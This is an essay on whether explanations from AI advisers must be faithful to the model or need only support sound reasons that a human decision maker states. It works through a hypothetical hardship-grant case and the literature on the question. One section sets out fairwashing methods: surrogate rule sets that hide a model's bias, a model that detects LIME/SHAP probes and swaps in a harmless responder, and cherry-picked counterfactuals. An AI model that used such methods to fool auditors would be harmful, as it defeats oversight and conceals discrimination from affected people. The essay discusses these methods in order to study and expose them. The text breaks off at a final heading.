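# Designing AI explanations so that human decision makers can justify their choices to others

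## How an AI adviser's explanation becomes a person's stated reasons

An AI adviser is a system that gives a score, a recommendation or a draft to a person who then makes the decision. Benefit offices use such systems to pick out risky claims, banks to rate borrowers, hospitals to read scans, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The decision maker is the person or body that makes the decision and answers for it. The decision maker often owes reasons to the affected person, the one the decision concerns. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) traces the practice of giving reasons to two needs. Reasons help outsiders oversee decisions they cannot watch being made, and giving reasons respects the affected person as someone who can weigh an argument.

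Many AI advisers now supply an explanation of why they gave their advice, produced either by the system itself or by a tool attached to it. The decision maker reads the explanation, decides, and then has to justify the decision to the affected person, a superior or a court. The grounds the decision maker gives them are the stated reasons. In *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, Ferreira and Monteiro (2021) drew this process as a cycle that runs from the system's developers through the decision maker to society. They noted that people must justify serious decisions to others whether or not they use software, and said they had not yet researched society's part of the cycle.

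### A hardship grant

In a hypothetical case, an officer decides on applications for a hardship grant. An AI adviser uses two factors to score each application for the risk that the applicant will misuse the money, and it recommends refusal at a score of 40 or more.

| Missed appointments | Certain home district | Risk score | Does the adviser recommend refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | No |
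| Yes | No | 20 | No |
| No | Yes | 10 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | Yes |

A permitted ground is a consideration on which the governing law allows a decision to rest. Here, missed appointments are a permitted ground for the officer to refuse a grant, but where someone lives is not. This applicant has missed appointments and lives in the district. The score is 50, and the adviser recommends refusal.

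In this table, the district matters only for people who miss their appointments, for whom it makes the difference between 20 and 50. An officer who saw only the 50 could not guess this.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) works in roughly this way. It runs a model over requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the model learned from past fraudulent claims, gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion. One large difference is that the officer in the invented hardship case sees the score and an explanation of it, while the DWP employee who handles a flagged request gets no risk rating and isn't told that the model referred it. DWP also mixes in requests from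 a control group to guard against bias. Any reasons the employee gives therefore have to come from the file.

### From the model to the decision maker

Explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a borrower who learns that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards the rejection of a loan application. Two common methods are SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs using a formula from game theory, and LIME, which builds a simpler model around the case at hand and uses that model's weights. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. In Górski's example, the lender would have approved an applicant aged 50 or younger. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before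 or alongside its answer. For the same borrower, it might read, "The applicant is 55, the repayments would continue past retirement, and income will probably fall by then, so refuse."

All of these look like reasons, but they may not be true accounts of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and pointed out that an explanation can have either without the other. The paragraph about retirement would be plausible but unfaithful if the borrower's postcode had produced the refusal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for current language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive yet fail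 to report what influenced the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by reading an explanation, however carefully, whether it is faithful to the model, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. If people decide better with an explanation, that does not show it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

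Intervention does provide evidence about faithfulness, a point that *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces through earlier research. In the simplest version, the removal test, researchers set one factor to a neutral value and check whether the advice changes. If an explanation names a factor as decisive but the advice stays the same without it, something is wrong with the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the change in the model's score, and how to combine the results. Researchers who choose differently can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will ever be wholly faithful,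 so they call for judging faithfulness by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

A failure at this step misleads the decision maker, who may be acting in good faith. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case, in which a biased hiring system recommends that Herbert, a personnel manager, reject April, a Black woman. Herbert reasonably trusts the system because a watchdog has accredited it, so he turns April down, with no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation had shown him that the system relied on her college, hobbies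 and postcode, he might have become suspicious, because such details can stand in for race. Baum and colleagues use the case to argue for giving Herbert an explanation. The case also implies that an unfaithful explanation, one that listed her grades and left out the postcode, would have been worse for him than none, because it would have reassured him.

A faithful explanation can also leave the decision maker unsure of the system's reason. Baum and colleagues suppose that April's mother bribed a university to admit her, and that Herbert receives a true counterfactual explanation that without the bribe, the system would have recommended April. He still cannot tell whether the system treated the bribe as a mark against her character or merely stopped counting the degree in her favour, and he might agree with only one of these reasons. The officer in the hardship case would have the same problem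 if truthfully told that the score would have been below 40 in another district. The officer could not tell whether the system counts the district against everyone who lives there or only against people who have missed appointments.

### From the decision maker to the affected person

Even when the AI's explanation is perfect, the hardship officer still has to write a letter to someone who will never see the model. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use AI at work, five of them in banking. The bankers' systems approved or denied loans, and the staff had to explain the results to customers, a role that Lee and colleagues call the "explainer-of-record". One banker said of the customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled having only an apology to offer when one person was approved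 and another in a very similar situation was denied. These workers wanted to be able to tell customers which factors shaped the denial and what the customer could change. Unlike the hardship officer, they did not control the outcome, so they were not decision makers in the full sense and had more excuse for offering only an apology. Sixteen interviews also cannot show how common their predicament is.

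Stated reasons are sincere if they are the reasons on which the decision maker acted. People can fail to give sincere reasons by lying, but also by not knowing why they acted. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The analysis covered the 1,269 people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. Among those who read ChatGPT's advice with an argument, 70% approved of pushing when the advice favoured it and 27% when the advice opposed it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, which is no real difference, so the argument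 was not what persuaded people. Yet people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than did people who followed the same advice from the "moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues find this consistent with rationalisation after the fact, in which people first take the advice and later see merit in it.

Participants in that experiment were not accountable to anyone for their choices, and a trolley problem is very different from a benefits file. Findings on the role of arguments also conflict. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's answers alone had little effect on people's moral judgments, but its reasoning did change them. The paper also cites an earlier finding that people who followed ChatGPT's moral advice underestimated its influence and thought their decisions were fully their own. Similarly, an officer could sincerely report that the missed appointments decided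 the case when the number 50 actually did.

By the usual philosophical test, that officer is not insincere. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, an essay on whether judges must believe the reasons in their opinions, counts a statement as sincere if the speaker means to say it and believes it. He adds that people who are mistaken about their own beliefs are not insincere. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a stricter sense of sincerity, in which the stated reasons must be the ones the decision maker acted on. People can fail this stricter test without lying. Neither sense requires full disclosure. In Schwartzman's example, a judge who has two sufficient reasons for a ruling but publishes only the one that the other judges on the panel accept is sincere, though not entirely open.

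When an officer rubber-stamps a recommendation, approving it without weighing it, the reasons in the letter will almost certainly differ from the officer's actual grounds. The letter may list missed appointments, for example, that the officer never considered. Offices can encourage rubber-stamping without intending to. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI's recommendation is on the table, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less, so an officer who was already inclined to refuse is the least likely to ask about the district.

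### Faithful, sincere, adequate

A sincere letter can still give inadequate reasons. Reasons are adequate if they meet the legal and social standard for the decision, whatever produced the advice. This has little to do with how the model works. In a study that Ferreira and Monteiro discuss, doctors who used an AI system to read chest X-rays often wanted support from outside the system, such as the patient's history or how common the condition is, rather than an account of how the system had processed the image. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) found the same distinction in *Two Means to an End Goal*, for which they interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, using a French welfare-fraud algorithm as the case. "Descriptive" explainability concerns how a system works, and "normative" explainability concerns why its decisions and its use are justified. One expert objected that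 a description of the system does not establish that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

People most easily mistake an explanation for a justification when the explanation is a feature attribution. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that the contributions SHAP or LIME assign to inputs do not by themselves amount to a legal or ethical justification. In credit law, for example, Górski cites a European directive that ties the assessment of a borrower to income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If a lender's model relied on the borrower's friends on a social network, a faithful attribution would accurately explain the model's output without giving the lender an acceptable reason for the decision.

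Schwartzman observed that a judge may be insincere and still justify a ruling, or sincere and fail to justify it. When an AI adviser is involved, we need to distinguish three properties, any of which can hold without the others. In each row below, the officer refuses the grant to the applicant with a score of 50.

| Factors in the explanation | What the officer acts on | Ground in the letter | What holds |
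|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and how they combine | District | The budget has run out (untrue) | Faithfulness only |
| Missed appointments only | District | District | Sincerity only |
| Missed appointments only | District | Missed appointments | Adequacy only |
| Missed appointments only | Missed appointments | Missed appointments | Sincerity and adequacy |

Suppose an officer acts on prejudice about the district but cites the missed appointments in the letter. The letter is adequate under a standard that requires only a true and permitted reason, but not under some legal standards, which also require the stated reason to be the one the officer acted on.

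The hard case is the officer who believes the explanation, acts on it and writes it in the refusal letter. The letter is honest, because the applicant did miss appointments and the rules allow refusal for that. But an applicant from the other side of town with the same record would have scored 20, the adviser would not have recommended refusal, and the officer might well have paid the grant. The officer cannot see this, and the applicant has no way to challenge it.

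People can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether anything went wrong, and where. Some would blame the explanation for leaving out the district, because they think an explanation must report what drove the model. Others would defend it because it led the officer to a ground that the applicant and a court can examine. They think it is enough for an explanation to help the officer give reasons that the law and the public can accept. Still others would say the problem began when the officer took the reasons from the adviser instead of working them out from the file. They think the officer has to do the reasoning, whatever the explanation contains.

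## The case for judging explanations by the reasons they support

Courts and agencies have always accepted people's reasons without being able to inspect their minds. Those who want to judge an AI adviser's explanation by the reasons it supports think the same standard should apply to software.

### How people reach a conclusion and how they defend it

Górski takes the central distinction from the philosophy of science, which separates how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) from how they defend it (the context of justification). A chemist who dreams of a molecule's structure still has to defend the idea with experiments, because the dream is not evidence for or against it. Górski applies the distinction to judges by drawing on legal realism, a school of thought that examines what actually influences their decisions. Intuition and bias can shape a ruling, but judges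 defend it in the published judgment by citing legal sources. Nobody expects a judge to provide a record of their neural activity or describe how their mind wandered during the hearing, yet Górski thinks explanation tools often give borrowers something similar.

Górski also compares a lender that uses an outside agency's credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. Polish courts can reject an expert's opinion, though they rarely do. Even when they follow it, they cannot simply write in the judgment that the expert settled the matter. Similarly, a bank may rely on the score but still has to say why this borrower should not get the loan. The comparison only partly supports Górski's view, because courts also let the parties question experts about their methods.

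Górski's full argument has three steps:

1. Explanation, in the technical sense, grew out of the needs of AI developers, who use it to find bugs and improve their models.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the decision and protect their interests.
3. Neither the raw output of an explanation tool nor a bare notice that the lender used AI gives them this knowledge.

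Górski concludes that the right to an explanation in EU credit law must include a right to a legal justification. Without one, it is a "regulatory fiction" in which lenders comply on paper and borrowers learn nothing useful. In studies that Górski cites, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the weights a model gives to different factors. These weights can also mislead, because income might carry half the weight across all of a lender's cases while credit history decided a particular borrower's case.

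These steps show that a technical explanation is not enough, but the borrower may still need one. Górski concedes that a borrower who learns that a model discriminates by age could use that fact in court.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the transfusion service will test for it. This motivating reason explains his donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

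Babic and colleagues argue that explanation tools cannot provide the motivating reasons they are supposed to provide. LIME, for example, fits a straight line to a model whose behaviour follows a curve. The line can match the curve at one applicant's case but diverges from it elsewhere, so the next applicant gets a different line and a different explanation. Normative reasons are easier to find because people can identify them by thinking about the decision itself.

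Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with American appeal courts. In many kinds of appeal, the court takes the facts as the trial judge found them and asks whether the stated reasons are sound. The appeal judges may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but this makes no legal difference. Babic and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect. An appeal reviews an existing justification, whereas a patient whom an algorithm has put low in a queue may be asking for the first one.

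They also point out that people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. People trust it because it has been through clinical trials and because they believe regulators care about safety. An AI adviser can earn trust in the same way, but only if it has gone through equivalent trials. Babic and colleagues accept this, since they require a model to be reliable as well as justifiable.

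A related argument holds that demanding a full causal account from software is a double standard, since people often rationalise their decisions afterwards. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that human and AI decision-making are not equally opaque. One difference is that people who give a reason are under pressure to act consistently with it later. An officer who tells one applicant that two missed appointments justify refusal will find it awkward to pay the next applicant with the same record. A SHAP chart does not constrain the model's next output in this way. Although this difference weakens the comparison between minds and models, it strengthens the case for having a person state the reasons.

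### What a justification has to contain

Górski holds that a justification states the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them with an argument that both the borrower and a supervisory body can follow. Formulas and numerical weights do not help the borrower. In such a letter, the lender might tell the 55-year-old it turned down that repayments would take half of the borrower's income after retirement, that its limit is a third, and that a smaller loan would fall within that limit. The borrower could then apply for less or provide evidence of a larger pension.

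Górski also cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Under these guidelines, an organisation should explain which categories of data it uses and why they are relevant, how it builds any profile of the person, why that profile is relevant, and how it uses the profile in the decision. It can explain all of this without revealing the details of its model.

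Hadfield's *Explanation and justification* calls for "justifiable AI", meaning AI whose decisions people can show to be justifiable under the rules and norms of their society. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may still fail that test. Gillis and Simons argue that the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom. They want less effort spent on technical explanations for isolated individuals and more on holding whole systems to account.

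Some people who ask for justifiable AI also want the model itself explained. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector from the Alan Turing Institute, Leslie (2019) makes project teams responsible for ensuring that their work is justifiable. To do so, they must be open about how they designed the system and make its decisions interpretable. On this account, explaining the model helps people justify its use.

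Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, a patient who asks why he is low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would be based on how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he and the other patients can expect to live. It might also exclude race and religion as reasons, whatever the consequences.

The same authors leave much open, including how to balance competing moral theories and whether to justify the process, the outcomes or both. But they say that justifications should generally not be automated, because facts alone cannot settle which moral principle to follow. Górski is more willing to let a language model draft the justification from the case data and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against errors. This would save time, but the officer could then approve the finished letter without thinking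 it through.

### The standard that already applies to people

European administrative law already has a standard for giving reasons, and AI arguably requires no new one. In Denmark, for example, a parent who looks after a seriously ill child at home can claim compensation for lost earnings. If the municipality refuses because the illness is not serious enough, its letter must identify the illness and the legal test and explain why the illness does not meet the test. The letter does not have to describe the caseworker's brain, upbringing or training. Germany also has a general duty to give reasons, while in France and Britain the duty comes from more specific rules.

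If the same standard applies when software helps with the decision, the agency remains fully responsible, and the parent can question the decision in ordinary language. No one has to lower the standard to fit what machines can do. Legal scholars have proposed a version of the Turing test for this purpose, in which a caseworker and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who does not know which draft is which, chooses the one that is more convincing and explains the decision better. The test's weakness is that current language models are very good at writing convincing drafts.

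The existing standard also requires more than a good argument. Danish law requires the explanation to be truthful. German law requires a statement of the essential reasons that led to the decision, and EU institutions must state the considerations of fact and law that determined theirs. A letter that cited a sound ground on which nobody had acted would not meet these requirements. So human standards may be enough for AI-assisted decisions, but they include sincerity as well as adequacy. They do not obviously require faithfulness to the model, because an officer who acts on the missed appointments can truthfully say so, whatever the model did.

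### Responsibility and the need for reasons

Baum and colleagues arrive at reasons from a different starting point, which is the need for someone to bear moral responsibility. Their argument about Herbert, the personnel manager, and April, the applicant he rejects on a biased system's advice, has six premises:

1. When an AI system contributes to a wrongful decision, it should be possible to hold someone responsible. The prospect of blame makes people careful. April should also be able to demand an apology and amends from someone, unlike the victim of a natural disaster.
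2. If the system decides alone, there is often nobody to blame. No person made the decision, and the developers and buyers may have been unable to foresee the error. They may even have built the least biased system possible.
3. A person should therefore often make the final decision. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a self-driving car that has no time to hand over control, or film recommendations, where little is at stake.
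4. People are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Likewise, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.
5. Without an explanation of the system's advice, the decision maker often lacks this knowledge.
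6. Reasons are the kind of explanation best suited to supplying it.

To support the fifth premise, Baum and colleagues suppose that Herbert reads the applications first and puts April in his top three, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so without an explanation he has no sensible way to choose between his judgement and the system's. Comparing their past performance might help, but their records may be similar, and it is hard to establish which of them has been right about job applicants.

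Baum and colleagues say that the system's advice is pointless when it agrees with Herbert, and that he cannot properly assess it when it disagrees. The first claim is too strong, because agreement from an independent and reliable source is a good reason for more confidence. The second is a real problem, and the advice could help most when it disagrees with him.

The sixth premise depends on what Herbert needs to settle the disagreement. He may disagree with the system about a fact, such as how much relevant experience April has, or he may agree on the facts but disagree about how they should affect the decision. An explanation should therefore show which information counted for or against April, how strongly, and whether any of it strengthened or cancelled the effect of other information. It can start with the most relevant points and give more on request.

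Baum and colleagues require the explanation to report information that actually contributed to the advice, and explicitly exclude confabulation. They want Herbert to see the system's motivating reasons so that he can check whether they are good ones, whereas Babic and colleagues would give up on the model's motivating reasons and look only for normative ones. Baum and colleagues accept an approximation, such as a simpler system that gives roughly the same advice in similar cases. But an explanation that listed April's grades and left out her postcode would fail their test, even if the grades were a lawful ground for turning her down.

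### Whether a model has reasons to give

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that this is a mistake because AI models have no motivating reasons to report. He criticizes Baum and colleagues, as well as Zerilli, who in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* defends explanations that people can interpret even when they are not faithful to how the network computes its predictions. Graff considers the two main families of theories about acting for a reason and finds that neither fits AI models.

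On causal accounts, a person's reasons for an action are internal states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause the action or dispose the person to it. A model also has internal states that cause its output. But having a motivating reason also means treating something as counting in favour of what one does, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to that.

On interpretative accounts, giving someone's reasons for a decision means showing that decision in a positive light from that person's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, and the decision maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Suppose a tool reports that April's postcode counted against her, and Herbert asks why a postcode should matter. A human recruiter might say that she lives too far away to arrive on time. LIME's output cannot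 answer his question, because it shows only that the postcode lowered her score. Herbert would get an answer from a language model, but its fluency would not establish that it was accurate, as Graff requires.

Baum and colleagues can reply that by "reason" they mean only information that plays a certain role in producing the advice, which does not imply that the system is aware of anything. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to give such talk of reasons a more rigorous basis. They start from a mathematical and philosophical theory of reasons and compute a vector, or list of numbers, for each neuron in a network. Even if these numbers describe each neuron's contribution well, Graff can still ask what makes the contribution a reason for the model and not merely a cause of its output.

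The thin sense of "reason" protects Baum and colleagues from the charge that they credit software with a mind. But Graff warns that talk of reasons may still create false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much. When a colleague gives Herbert a reason, he can assume that some view about good employees lies behind it, and he may assume the same about the system. Graff goes further in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, and argues that AI systems lack moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life".

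Most of the argument from responsibility still holds, because its first five premises don't assume that the system has reasons. They require only that Herbert know enough about its advice to understand what he is doing if he follows it. Graff thinks causal explanations suit these systems better, and such explanations can convey much of what the sixth premise requires.

The bribe that got April into university might count against her character or merely cancel the credit for her degree. Herbert could remove the degree from her application and see whether the bribe still lowers her ranking. If it does, the bribe counts against her independently of the degree. If it no longer makes a difference, its effect was to cancel the degree. Neither result settles whether the bribe ought to matter. Herbert has to decide that himself, so the reasons he gives will be his own. Górski and Babic and colleagues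 avoid Graff's objection altogether, because the reasons they ask for never belonged to the model.

### The hardship letter

In the hardship case, if the explanation leads the officer to rely on the missed appointments, a true and permitted ground, the applicant gets a letter they can use. They can check the record, show that one of the dates fell during a hospital stay, or argue that the rule does not cover appointments the office itself moved. If the officer has acted on the missed appointments, a reviewer might suspect the district's effect on the score but would not need to investigate it, just as with the trial judge's past as a prosecutor.

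This is a good defence of a single letter, but it has problems when applied to a year of cases. The adviser recommends refusal only for people who have missed appointments and also live in the district. If officers always follow its advice, they will refuse only people who live in the district, even though every refusal letter can truthfully cite missed appointments.

Babic and colleagues answer with the example of a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The rule may stand if White patients really are sicker, but its justification may fail if the hospital is not recognising illness in Black patients. The grants office could make a similar check, without looking inside the model, by comparing people inside and outside the district who missed appointments. It would find that it pays people from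 outside the district with the same record, and it would have to justify the difference or stop relying on the adviser.

This answer makes the view more demanding, because an explanation must now lead to an acceptable letter whose ground also fits the office's other decisions. No officer can check that from one file, and someone has to think of sorting the cases by district. Babic and colleagues describe an otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, to show that understanding an algorithm does not always make people trust it. The example also shows why understanding is useful, since anyone who could read the algorithm would immediately see a rule that an auditor with no record of the patients' cars would never find.

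## The case for judging explanations by faithfulness to the model

People who judge explanations by their faithfulness to the model blame the hardship officer's mistake on the explanation that left out the district. They argue that an explanation that misreports how the model reached its output, even if it reads well, hides what the officer, the applicant and a court most need to know.

### The largest factor and the deciding factor

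Suppose the officer receives a SHAP chart. Its formula, the Shapley value, was designed to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the "payout" is the rise in the risk score from 10, for an applicant with neither factor, to 50, for an applicant with both. The method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order, records how much the score rises at each step, and takes the average. With two factors, A and B, the share of A is

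φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

where v is the score when only the factors in brackets are present, and ∅ means that neither is.

| Order of adding the factors | Rise from missed appointments | Rise from district |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| District first | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 15 |

The two shares add up to 40, the whole rise from 10 to 50. Missed appointments are the largest factor and a permitted ground, so an officer who read only the top line of the chart could honestly write that they were the main reason for the advice.

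The removal test gives a different result. If the office sets the district to "no" and changes nothing else, the score drops from 50 to 20, which is below the threshold of 40, so the adviser no longer recommends refusal. The advice therefore depended on the district. It also depended on the missed appointments, since the score without them is 10.

The chart is accurate but easy to misread. The district adds nothing on its own but 30 points together with missed appointments, and the Shapley method splits those points equally between the two. The chart also leaves out the threshold. If the adviser recommended refusal at 15 points, the shares would still be 25 and 15, but removing the district would leave a score of 20 and the same recommendation. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, found this problem when they compared SHAP with counterfactual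 explanations in three case studies. A factor with a large weight may have no effect on the decision, and the weights alone do not show whether it does. They prefer to define an explanation as a set of inputs that would change the decision if they changed, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. The hardship case has two such explanations, the missed appointments alone and the district alone.

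### Making a biased model look fair

Some organisations have a motive to mislead, though nobody in the hardship case meant to. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that companies care about fairness because of regulators and their public image, and that appearing fair is enough for both.

One way to appear fair is to publish a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the outputs of a complicated one. Developers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, or how often its outputs match the original's, but high fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* gives the example of a system that uses ethnicity to predict reoffending. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, an explanation that cites age will often predict the system's output correctly but be wrong about the cause.

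Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can use different inputs from the model. If two inputs always rise and fall together, a model that uses only the first and a surrogate that uses only the second will agree on every case. To test whether such surrogates fool people, they asked 47 law students which details about a defendant a model should use to advise on bail. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that did the opposite, along with three surrogates that matched its outputs in 97% to 99% of cases. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

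| What the students saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the court history they wanted | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 70% |
| Surrogate with the court history only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students looked for acceptable grounds, found them and approved the model, much like a reader who judges an explanation by the reasons it supports. A well-meaning developer who tested all three surrogates and kept the one that users found most sensible would have chosen the most misleading one.

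In the same year, *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and automated it. Its program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a model while treating two groups more equally than the model does. In one test, a model used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and its rate of high-income predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found rules that agreed with the model on 91% of people and had a gap of less than 6 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the model but the least important in the rules.

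The program did less well on records of reoffending in Florida, where the best rules that at least halved the racial gap agreed with the model only 75% of the time, which a careful auditor might have noticed. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. For every woman tested whom the census model had placed in the lower income group, the researchers found rules that gave the same answer as the model and showed no unfairness among similar people.

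Later work has mostly made the problem look worse. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that dishonest explanations can also apply to people they were not built for, and that the attack can transfer from one model to another. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews other attacks. In one from 2020, a biased model comes with a detector that recognises the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP use to probe it, and a harmless model answers those inputs instead. The review also cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when outsiders can see all of a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and does not inspect the model.

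A company can mislead people with explanations that are true. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine that Bob's model turns down Alice for a loan. Bob tells her, truthfully, that she would have succeeded if she had earned more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, works for two more years and reapplies successfully. But she would also have succeeded the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few details as possible, so he should have given her this one, but he withheld it.

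Hinns and colleagues found that auditors struggle to detect this kind of selection even with full access to the procedure, because many counterfactuals are valid and there are several respectable ways to rank them. Bob could look at the results and then announce a ranking that favours the explanation he wants. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance, but even that might fail in the hardship case. "You would have passed if you had kept your appointments" and "You would have passed if you had lived elsewhere" are both true, and each changes one detail. A rule that prefers the fewest changes would rank them equally, and the office could choose the appointments explanation every time.

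These studies show what a dishonest company could do, but none measures how often companies do it. A benefits office may have little reason to try. Still, the studies show that neither a sensible list of factors nor a high fidelity score is good evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### What the officer and the applicant need to know

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that even if only results matter, the results that count are the final decisions, which a person makes. He is replying to some philosophers who think that an adviser needs no explanation if it is accurate enough. He cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own, and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when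 the system disagreed. In another study, recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than recruiters with one that was 75% accurate.

The officer has to follow the adviser when it is right and override it when it is wrong. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help much with this applicant. Buijsman argues that a good explanation would help, because it would let the officer check whether the adviser used the right information and combined it sensibly.

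An unfaithful explanation leads the officer to check the wrong thing. If the officer is told that missed appointments drove the recommendation, they look up the attendance record, find that the applicant did miss appointments, and follow the recommendation with more confidence. An officer who knew that the district drove the recommendation would have disregarded it.

The damage can spread to other cases. After seeing several refusals explained this way, the officer may conclude that the adviser treats missed appointments as enough reason to refuse a grant. When an applicant from another district has the same record but scores only 20, the officer may assume the adviser overlooked something and refuse that grant too.

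Buijsman's second argument concerns mistakes that someone has to correct later. People can accept every fact in a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but only if they know it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) likewise finds that people cannot meaningfully contest a decision when they don't understand why it went against them. The applicant's strongest argument is about the district, not the appointments, but nothing in the hardship letter would prompt them to make it. Alice had a complaint about sex discrimination on the day Bob turned her down, but because she didn't know his reasoning, she spent the next two years earning a raise instead of making the complaint.

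The office's engineers would also be misled, and might spend weeks cleaning up the attendance data. Engineers can sometimes guess the cause of an error from the output alone. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but he expects most errors to be subtler.

He concedes that in most experiments, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions. But the participants were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so he thinks the tools failed to make the systems understandable, which leaves open whether understanding would help. This reading is fair, but it leaves his case for explanations resting largely on a few studies of tools built for one task and on what explanations do between people. He requires only that someone can explain the final decision,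 not that every model has a faithful explanation. An office can also meet this requirement by using an opaque system for a task further from the final decision.

### Whether people meet the same standard

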